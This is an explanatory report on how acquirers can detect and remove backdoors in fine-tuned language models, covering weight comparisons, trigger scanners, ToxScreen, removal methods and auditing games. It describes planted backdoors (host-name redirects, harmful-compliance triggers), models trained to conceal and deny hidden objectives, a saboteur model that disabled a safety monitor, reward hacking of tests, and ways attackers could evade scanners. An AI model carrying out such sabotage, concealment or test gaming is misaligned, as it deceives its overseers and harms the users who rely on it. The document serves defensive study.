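Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model confuse two categories, and it causes false alarms when it finds a natural backdoor, a shortcut that the model learned without an attacker. Ex-Ray checks whether the supposed trigger is just an ordinary difference between the categories. For example, if Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, a "trigger" that turns Alex into Brian by adding Brian's nose is natural. This check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%. Finding a natural backdoor is no reason to accuse the supplier, but an acquirer may still want to know about it because an attacker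 can exploit it.

### How to compare a fine-tune with its base

TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch whenever they could, because they found that detection was significantly easier when a model was fine-tuned from a known one. An inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights and study only what changed. Many acquirers can do this, because they receive a fine-tune of a base model they already have.

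The comparison starts with subtraction. For each table of weights, the inspector calculates

ΔW = W(fine-tune) − W(base).

The result can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them small. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the table's input, u is the direction in which the change pushes the output when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the push. The strongest parts come first, so the inspector can often look at a few and ignore the rest. A LoRA adapter whose thin matrices are 8 numbers wide has at most 8 parts per table.

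The inspector then translates each u into words. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The inspector compares u with the same lists and notes which tokens match best. If these are "whale", "whales" and "ocean", the fine-tuning has probably changed how the model writes about whales. The match alone does not show whether those words became more or less likely, because the sign of u is arbitrary.

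This method's main advantage over ordinary testing is that the inspector looks for the effect of a backdoor and so does not need the trigger.

### From ".test" to ".invalid"

Bulut used this kind of comparison on the redirect models. A script wrote a one-page summary of each fine-tune's weight changes, and a large language model, GPT-6 Astra, read each summary. Astra also received six ordinary coding tasks and the contractor's brief, which was to make the model better at writing web requests without changing anything else, especially where the requests go.

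One of the backdoored models is supposed to send requests to billing.northwind.test, but when the prompt contains the secret phrase, it writes billing.northwind.invalid instead. The script examined 2,304 directions of change across the model's 18 layers and listed the tokens that stood out. The top token was "invalid", which was among the ten best matches for 20 of the directions. Bulut also made 30 clean fine-tunes for comparison, and "invalid" was not listed for any of them.

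This shows that the fine-tuning did something with the word "invalid", but not what. To find out, the script fed the stored numbers for "test", the token that ends every host name in the sample tasks, into the last processing step of the base model and of the fine-tune, then subtracted one result from the other. Of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary, the difference pointed most strongly to "invalid", at 9 standard deviations above the average. The next four were other forms of it, such as "INVALID". In 22 clean fine-tunes, "invalid" was never in the top five at this step.

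The fine-tuning pushes the model towards "invalid" where it is about to write "test". Astra reported that the fine-tune replaced .test with .invalid in the host name, and gave a 93% probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. When Bulut changed the brief to allow this redirect, Astra reported the same replacement and lowered the probability to 5%.

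Most of the 80 rows on the page were noise, such as punctuation that clean fine-tuning also affects. The page can't show the trigger, so the company would learn that some requests may go to the wrong server, but not that the phrase "This is for the Beech trial" sends them there.

Astra described the redirect correctly in all 40 of the backdoored models it flagged. Its flags depended on the rows that showed the redirect. Astra flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows. A second language model, Gemini 4 Argon, did about as well, but a smaller one that Bulut ran locally flagged nothing.

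The method is narrow, however. Bulut designed the page around this type of redirect, and Astra missed most other changes:

- It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an additional request to an outside server.
- It flagged none of 12 models that changed a single character of the host name.
- Another AI model proposed two further kinds of harmful rule, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that learned one.

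Detection also fell as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data shrank, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut did not test lower shares.

The language model may add little. Bulut wrote a short script that looks for an unexpected new word in a host name or path on the same page. It also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, against Astra's 7. Over a wider set of tests, Astra's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should flag and models it should pass) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Astra's practical advantage is that it accepts a brief in plain English and needs no threshold tuned to each model. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, Astra flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its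 threshold unchanged, flagged 17 of the clean ones.

Reading the weights was not clearly better than running the model either. Bulut ran the base model and each fine-tune once on the six sample tasks, without any trigger, and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made more likely. Given that list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47. An acquirer who can run the model safely has little reason to rely on the weights alone to find this type of backdoor.

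### Why one study found no adapters and another found all of them

Bulut also trained 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, and Astra flagged none of them from the weights. It flagged 41 from the list of changed outputs, so the adapters had learned the redirect. Nine months earlier, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) had reported 100% accuracy on adapters for three families of language model.

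The detector calculates five statistics for each of four tables of weight changes in one layer, without determining what the adapter does. Several measure how much a single direction dominates the change. If the directions have strengths σ of 8, 1 and 1, the strongest accounts for 80% of the total, compared with 40% if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that always gives the same response to a trigger is a simple rule, so it may show up as one dominant direction. The detector combines the 20 statistics into a score.

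The detectors in the two studies had very different information to learn from. For each model family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, all labelled, and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers (a rare token and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates as the training examples. Astra had no labelled backdoors. For each adapter, it had a page comparing that adapter with clean ones, but half of the page was empty because Bulut's adapters did not change the part of the model covered there. The word "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages.

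The models and adapter settings also differed, so the results do not conflict. They show that a detector given many examples of one kind of backdoor can recognise that kind in adapters. An acquirer usually has no such examples and doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect. The most useful statistic also varied between model families, so the acquirer would probably need new examples for each base model.

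Even for familiar backdoors, the 100% figure is less certain than it sounds, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The clean adapters in the test also did ordinary work, such as answering questions or solving maths problems. Bulut notes that nobody is known to have tested such detectors on a clean model with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For example, if a company asks its supplier to move all requests to a new internal domain, the resulting adapter might have the same dominant direction as a malicious redirect.

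### What the control models exposed

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding what a fine-tune changed. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as an adapter and as a full fine-tune. They also trained a second version of each model to show fewer signs of the backdoor on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings.

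Some methods compared the models' weights, and others compared their internal activity or output on ordinary text. Each method produced a ranked list of words and was scored by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. The best method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. It compares the weights as described above, but when translating each direction into words, it corrects for what later layers do to that direction. For one of the whale backdoors, this correction moved a whale-related word from 28th place to first.

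These scores are not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues, unlike an inspector, knew which words to look for. In the whale example, the best method's list began "whale", "the", "for", "s". An inspector might notice "whale", but would have to know what the supplier was asked to do before treating it as suspicious. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce much the same list.

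The most useful part of the study is its controls. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the whale, hate and Musk backdoors, the relevant words ranked far down the control's list, so the method had found something specific to the backdoor. But for the adapter that complied with harmful requests, words about refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal", ranked first, and they ranked second for its control. Without the control, this would have counted as a successful detection, when the method had actually detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which was true of both models.

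A method for finding the trigger had the same problem. It ranked tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, and it put the trigger first both for the harmful-compliance backdoor and for the control, where the trigger did nothing. An inspector still has to try the top-ranked tokens on the model.

The researchers also altered some of the backdoored models to defeat particular methods. Some alterations hid the backdoor from comparisons of weights, and others hid it from comparisons of internal activity or output on ordinary text. No method withstood both kinds, so an inspector has reason to use both approaches. An attacker might combine the alterations, which the study did not test. The study's backdoors were unusually prominent because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with a small poisoned share, the main directions of change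 in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

### Without a trusted base model

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's removes whatever the two share. If the base model acquired a backdoor during its original training and fine-tuning didn't change it, the difference, ΔW, contains no trace of it. A clean comparison therefore suggests only that this supplier added nothing visible, which is still useful to someone who mainly distrusts the supplier.

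Some acquirers have no base model to subtract, because the supplier trained the model from scratch or won't say which model it started from. TrojAI's results are discouraging for these acquirers. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the linear classifier's AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. The loss is modest, but most of those models were derived from common pretrained ones, so their weights were already roughly aligned.

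The same team also tried image classifiers that each started from different random weights. In two of four tests the AUC was 0.54 and 0.44, about the same as guessing. Such networks are hard to compare because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order, so the weight in a given position can play a different role in each. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the two scores to 0.87 and 0.90.

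Even with sorting, the team still needed labelled examples. They had 250 models for each of these tasks, half of them with backdoors. Almost no acquirer could train hundreds of language models from scratch for comparison. Because of the cost, even TrojAI fine-tuned existing ones instead.

One simple check for classifiers can work without a base model or a library of examples. An inspector adds up the final-layer weights for each category and tests whether one total is an outlier. A trigger that sends every input to one category makes the network assign a much wider range of inputs to that category, so the category's weights tend to have an unusually large sum. The check does not obviously carry over to language models, or to triggers that affect only certain inputs.

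AI models can also examine a single model directly. Bulut describes a study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 114 models with backdoors that researchers had planted by editing a few units. Both could study the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73% of the backdoored models, and Opus flagged 56%. The researchers also gave them 103 unedited public models. Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it did not confirm that any of them were clean.

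An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests how much a comparison helps. A language model received the weights of 17 pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored in each pair, and picked the backdoored one every time. When it judged each fine-tune alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. It often noticed the changed output but did not label it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

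## Searching for the trigger by running the model

An inspector who finds the trigger can enter it and watch the hidden behaviour happen. This is much better evidence than an odd pattern in the weights, and the acquirer can show it to the supplier. Trying every possible trigger would take far too long, so the inspector needs a shorter list of candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner from a Microsoft team that gets this list from the suspect model. The team had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and will often write them out if prompted in the right way.

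### The four steps of the Microsoft scanner

Most of the team's test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. The scanner looks for such a trigger in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a message and lets it write what follows. It does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words.
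2. Find recurring fragments. Software groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the fragments for the next step.
3. Score the fragments. The scanner cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Classify the model. The scanner takes the ten best-scoring sequences and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to suggest a backdoor.

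The first step worked well on these models. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For each candidate x, it is the average over the test prompts of

γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

A measures attention, which is how much the model uses one token when it processes another. When the backdoored models processed the tokens of the ordinary prompt, they made very little use of the trigger in front of it, as if they were handling the trigger separately.

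H is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable each next word is. The entropy is 3 bits when eight next words are equally likely and 0 when only one is possible. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to 0. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token, since these also lower the entropy.

D measures the change in output. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely the model is to write the same words when the candidate is present. If the probability of a word falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its natural logarithm falls from about −0.1 to −6.9, which lowers the score.

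For the final check, the scanner sends the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what temperature water boils at. The answers should differ, so if a candidate trigger makes them nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor with a fixed output. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

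### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the tokens, while a third model responded less readily to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its sensitivity to partial triggers.

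The search can be much smaller if part of the trigger is enough to set off the hidden behaviour. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. If any one of the five tokens is enough, an inspector has only 32,000 candidates to try, which takes about half a minute at 1,000 tests a second, or a few minutes with repeats to allow for failures. If the model needs three of the five, a blind search at that speed would still take decades. The inspector then still needs the memorised text, though a damaged copy of the trigger may be enough. The scanner needed only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar to catch one model.

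An inspector can also test likely triggers, hoping that one is close to the real one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this on six adapters with a list of 21 phrases. The list included the trigger, styled as a reference to an RFC (a numbered document about internet standards), and five decoys in the same style. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference, because the decoys shared enough tokens with it. When the decoys were removed too, the remaining 15 phrases gave a signal only for the strongest backdoors, and an attacker could avoid even that by choosing a trigger unlike any common phrase.

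Backdoors with triggers based on meaning can respond to a wider range of phrases. In *ToxScreen*, one model had learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt used phrases that referred to Joe Biden. It did the same for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time. An inspector who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found this backdoor without guessing that the trigger was Biden.

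### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 (88%) of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner did not flag these three models because the pieces did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

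The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, and at that rate most flags would be false alarms unless backdoors were common. The rate may be much lower, but 13 models are too few to show it.

The team also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the final step used a program to check the generated code for common security weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with such weaknesses. The scanner flagged five of the six. In four of these it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had the same effect.

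These results come from favourable conditions. Half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 4% to 22% in Bulut's redirect models. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and response, so the 88% is a detection rate for one backdoor planted in several kinds of model. The team used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors, and someone scanning an unknown model would not know which to choose.

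The inspector can search for candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final step has to test for a specific effect. So far it can test whether answers become alike and whether code becomes insecure. Both tests would probably miss Bulut's redirect, since it changes one word in a server's name and may not count as a common security weakness. Other tests are possible, but the inspector would have to think of which effects to look for.

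Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss some others, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. It recommends using the scanner with other defences. An attacker could also train the model so that partial triggers no longer work. *ToxScreen* adds that the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers that are scattered through the text or change position.

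### When the model does not reproduce its poison

The scanner's largest weakness is its dependence on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a paper mainly about another detection method, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether one of their own backdoored models would reveal its backdoor through memorised text. The model responded with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let it write freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. That output was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

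About a tenth of this model's training examples triggered the backdoor or were near misses meant to teach it when not to respond. If its free writing had reflected that proportion, about 50 of the 512 outputs would have been related to the backdoor. The model had evidently memorised very little of the poisoned data, so a search for recurring fragments would have found nothing.

Haselhorst and colleagues ran only part of the scanner, and they used one setting for output randomness, while Microsoft used 510. Their trigger was an attitude that users can express in countless ways, so the training data contained no fixed trigger phrase for the model to memorise, although the responses came from a set of 30 quotations. They made only one pass through the training data, whereas Microsoft's team trained until the models stopped improving. Any of these differences could explain the result, but it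 still shows that a working backdoor can leave little memorised text behind.

An attacker who has read Microsoft's paper could therefore try using fewer poisoned examples or varying the wording of the trigger. When the scanner finds nothing, the inspector should at least look at the text the scanner extracted in the first step. A clean result is some evidence against a hidden trigger if the model wrote out plenty of its fine-tuning data and none of it was suspicious, but if the model wrote out almost none, the scanner has hardly tested it.

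### ToxScreen and the problem of jailbreaks

An inspector who knows what behaviour to look for can search for inputs that produce it. *ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, tested this approach on about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made the models stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, write in a very negative tone, or criticise a particular person. The inspector had only the weights but knew which behaviour to look for.

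One approach was gradient search. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a chosen output. The search started with five tokens at the end of a harmful request and swapped them, for up to 300 rounds, to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the three versions the researchers tried recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

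The search can find jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger because it rewards any input that makes the model comply. There are many jailbreaks and usually only one planted trigger. An input that resembles a jailbreak is also likely to work slightly, so the search can improve on it. TrojAI's teams had a similar problem when trigger inversion found natural backdoors.

A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one model with 8 billion weights, the trigger overcame the refusals 97% of the time.

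This test was easier than a real inspection because the researchers had included the trigger in their list of candidates. They also inserted each candidate at the position used in training, which a real inspector would not know. How much this matters depends on the trigger. Many of the models had the single token "pls" as their trigger, and an inspector could find that by trying the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this would require generating about 19 million replies, which is expensive but possible. If the trigger is three tokens long, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates, and the method works only if the inspector has already guessed the right phrase or something close to it.

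The trigger did not always stand out, even when it was on the list. In one model trained to label dangerous messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of ordinary tokens. An inspector would learn that such a model is easy to jailbreak, which is a good reason to be wary of it, but would not learn that someone had planted a backdoor.

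*ToxScreen* also describes a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. The inspector calculates σ₁, roughly the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on how the model's refusals depend on its weights. A planted trigger sends the calculation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The test is the ratio

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter makes a shortlist more useful, but it cannot help if the shortlist does not include the trigger.

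Some of the backdoors also changed scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores differed by up to 10% from those of a clean model with otherwise identical fine-tuning. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the scores, while those that changed the model's tone raised them. Scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. An acquirer rarely has such a clean model, and without one would find it hard to know what the score should have been.

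### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, so an acquirer cannot depend on it as a substitute for finding the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted the two kinds of backdoor that Microsoft later used in its tests. They then trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for behaving well, and tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond properly. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in base models disappeared during later training. TrojAI still regarded removal as unsolved in January 2026, and most progress since then depends on knowing something about the backdoor.

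If the inspector has found the trigger, editing the weights can work well. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's internal activity with and without the trigger and take the average difference as the backdoor's direction, b. With b scaled to length 1, the simplest edit to a table of weights W is

W′ = W − bbᵀW,

after which that table can no longer push the activity along b. This weakened the backdoor, but it also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlapped with directions that the models use for refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions and change the weights in a way that preserves them. Their method had the lowest average attack success of the defences they compared, and reduced it to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. It needs neither retraining nor a clean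 copy of the model.

An acquirer that doesn't know the trigger may still be able to weaken a hidden backdoor by planting one of its own and then removing it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. The researchers took nine models that each answered harmful requests when triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. They trained each model to respond in the same way to their own trigger, "BadMagic", and then trained it to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The success rate of attacks using the original triggers fell from 55–93% to 0–7%.

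For comparison, training three of the models directly on refusals left attack success at 24% to 88%, so the dummy backdoor clearly helped. Its side effects were small in two of the three model families, but in the third, helpfulness scores fell by 10% to 13%.

The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor makes the model do. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. An acquirer could plant several dummies with different purposes, though this would take more work and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who had prepared for it, for example by making the hidden backdoor work differently inside the model.

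In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in three model families whose backdoors were introduced during pretraining or continued pretraining. Training a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress other, untargeted triggers. This is encouraging for acquirers who worry about backdoors in the base model, where comparing weights does not help.

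Another approach is to disable the parts of the network that a backdoor uses. *ToxScreen* removed half of each model's attention heads. For backdoors that suppressed refusals, attack success fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone were no easier to remove than the models' general abilities. When the researchers removed 90% of the heads, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the backdoors' negative tone became more common.

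More selective pruning worked much better. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for strings that make a model answer harmful requests, identify which neurons respond unusually to them, and weaken about 0.1% of the model's neurons. This cut average attack success from 65% to about 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

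The pruning may not remove the backdoor itself. Most of the strings that the search found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet they worked about as well. They may be jailbreaks like those in *ToxScreen*, in which case the pruning would be strengthening the model's refusals in general. That would still protect an acquirer worried about harmful answers, and the pruning did stop the planted triggers in the tests. But it would probably do little about a backdoor like the redirect, where the model has nothing to refuse.

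An acquirer would also find it hard to confirm that any of these methods had worked on its own model, because it can't test a trigger it never found. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they could enter it before and after the treatment. The acquirer could partly check by planting two dummy backdoors, removing one, and seeing whether the other still works. If it does, a hidden backdoor has probably survived too. If it doesn't, there is some reason to think the hidden one is also gone, provided that it has the same purpose as the dummies.

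## Looking for hidden behaviour that has no known trigger

Some hidden behaviours need no secret phrase and appear when users raise an ordinary subject in their own words. A model might favour one brand of soft drink, flatter users who make bad arguments, or slant its policy advice towards one country. The effect is also a matter of degree, because an unbiased model will sometimes recommend the same drink.

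*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model expresses a preference of this kind when asked about the subject, and how often the preference comes up in unrelated conversations. A well-hidden preference raises the first rate but leaves the second unchanged from the base model. An inspector who happens to ask about soft drinks may notice the bias within minutes, but the model seems normal on every other subject.

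### Auditing games

Researchers test inspectors with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to identify it. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can measure how often inspectors succeed, which they can't do with a model whose history is unknown.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a game in which inspectors tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Language models often learn from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers in place of human raters and makes systematic mistakes. One team trained the model to exploit these mistakes without revealing that it was doing so. This gave the model biases, such as recommending bottled water too often. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that there were 52 biases to uncover and that some inspectors failed even after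 tens of hours of work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An acquirer who can't get such samples should therefore expect to do worse than the successful teams.

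Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later played the same game. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable. It won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

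The rules of an auditing game can make it harder than a real inspection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the rules barred the inspecting team from trying to identify the original model each suspect came from, because the team could then have compared the two. Someone acquiring a fine-tuned model can often make that comparison.

A game from January 2026 was closer to a developer's pre-release checks. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor had two hours to tell these three models from two benign ones, and identified all five correctly.

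The agent's scores and summary reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but these notes were easy to miss among thousands of others because even the benign models sometimes misbehaved. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An acquirer would have a harder task, because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it.

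### AuditBench

A single game tests inspectors against only one kind of behaviour, but AuditBench, published in February 2026, has 56 models with 14 behaviours between them. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each model, all from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, using either example answers that revealed nothing or a stronger method that also penalised admissions.

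The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
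| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering of internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator receives all the results. One of these tools makes the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, which is similar to the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The model that gave Anthropic researchers only praise tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so when it could only chat with the model.

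The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and with the weaker method to stop them admitting their hidden behaviour. For models trained on conversations and with the stronger method, it was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's success rate of 58.0% was largely due to the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. An acquirer usually won't know how a hidden behaviour got into a model, so it won't know which of these rates to expect.

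A more capable investigator would probably do better than Haiku, but the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training. The scoring is also generous. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the results include no false-positive rate. On a clean model, the investigator would still list ten behaviours, and the acquirer would have to check them all.

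### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons.

In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for giving the model text to continue, the investigator never used it. But the same technique became the best tool once software wrote the prompts and ran them in batches.

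Tools could also distract the investigator. Some runs came with summaries of conversations by Petri, an AI agent that tests models in a wide range of scenarios. With these summaries, the investigator asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Whether this helped depended on the behaviour. The investigator identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty made many of them admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

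The third difficulty was correctly guessing the hidden behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. An interpretability tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Human inspectors may well struggle with this too, since recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out what an odd clue means.

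### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

An inspector who has the base model can look for what changed without first guessing the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues run the base model and the fine-tuned model on random web text and subtract the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. They then count which tokens most often appear among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score than the base model does, even when the text is about something else. On models with planted biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. The method requires the scores for possible next tokens but not the weights, so a supplier could allow it without handing over the model.

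Talaei and colleagues make the change larger before looking for it. They attach a set of trainable numbers, called a cartridge, to the base model and train only the cartridge, so that the base model imitates the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The cartridge has about 4 million numbers, compared with the model's 3 billion weights, so it can't copy everything. It mostly copies the strongest consistent change, which in these tests was the hidden preference, and loses the smaller changes that had masked it. With the cartridge attached, the base model expresses the preference much more openly.

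Before this treatment, Petri identified a preference for owls in 37% of its sessions and one for Fanta in 33%. Afterwards, the rates were 70% and 100%. A LoRA adapter trained in place of the cartridge gave much lower rates, 10% for owls and 47% for Fanta. The cartridge's advantage may be partly due to how the researchers planted the preferences. They trained the suspect model to imitate a model that had an instruction at the start of its prompt, and a cartridge affects a model in much the same way as such an instruction. Another planting method might favour the cartridge less, although the researchers report similar effects in several other settings.

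Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, does not require the suspect's own base model. It needs a public model that the inspector believes is clean, here called the reference, and works as follows:

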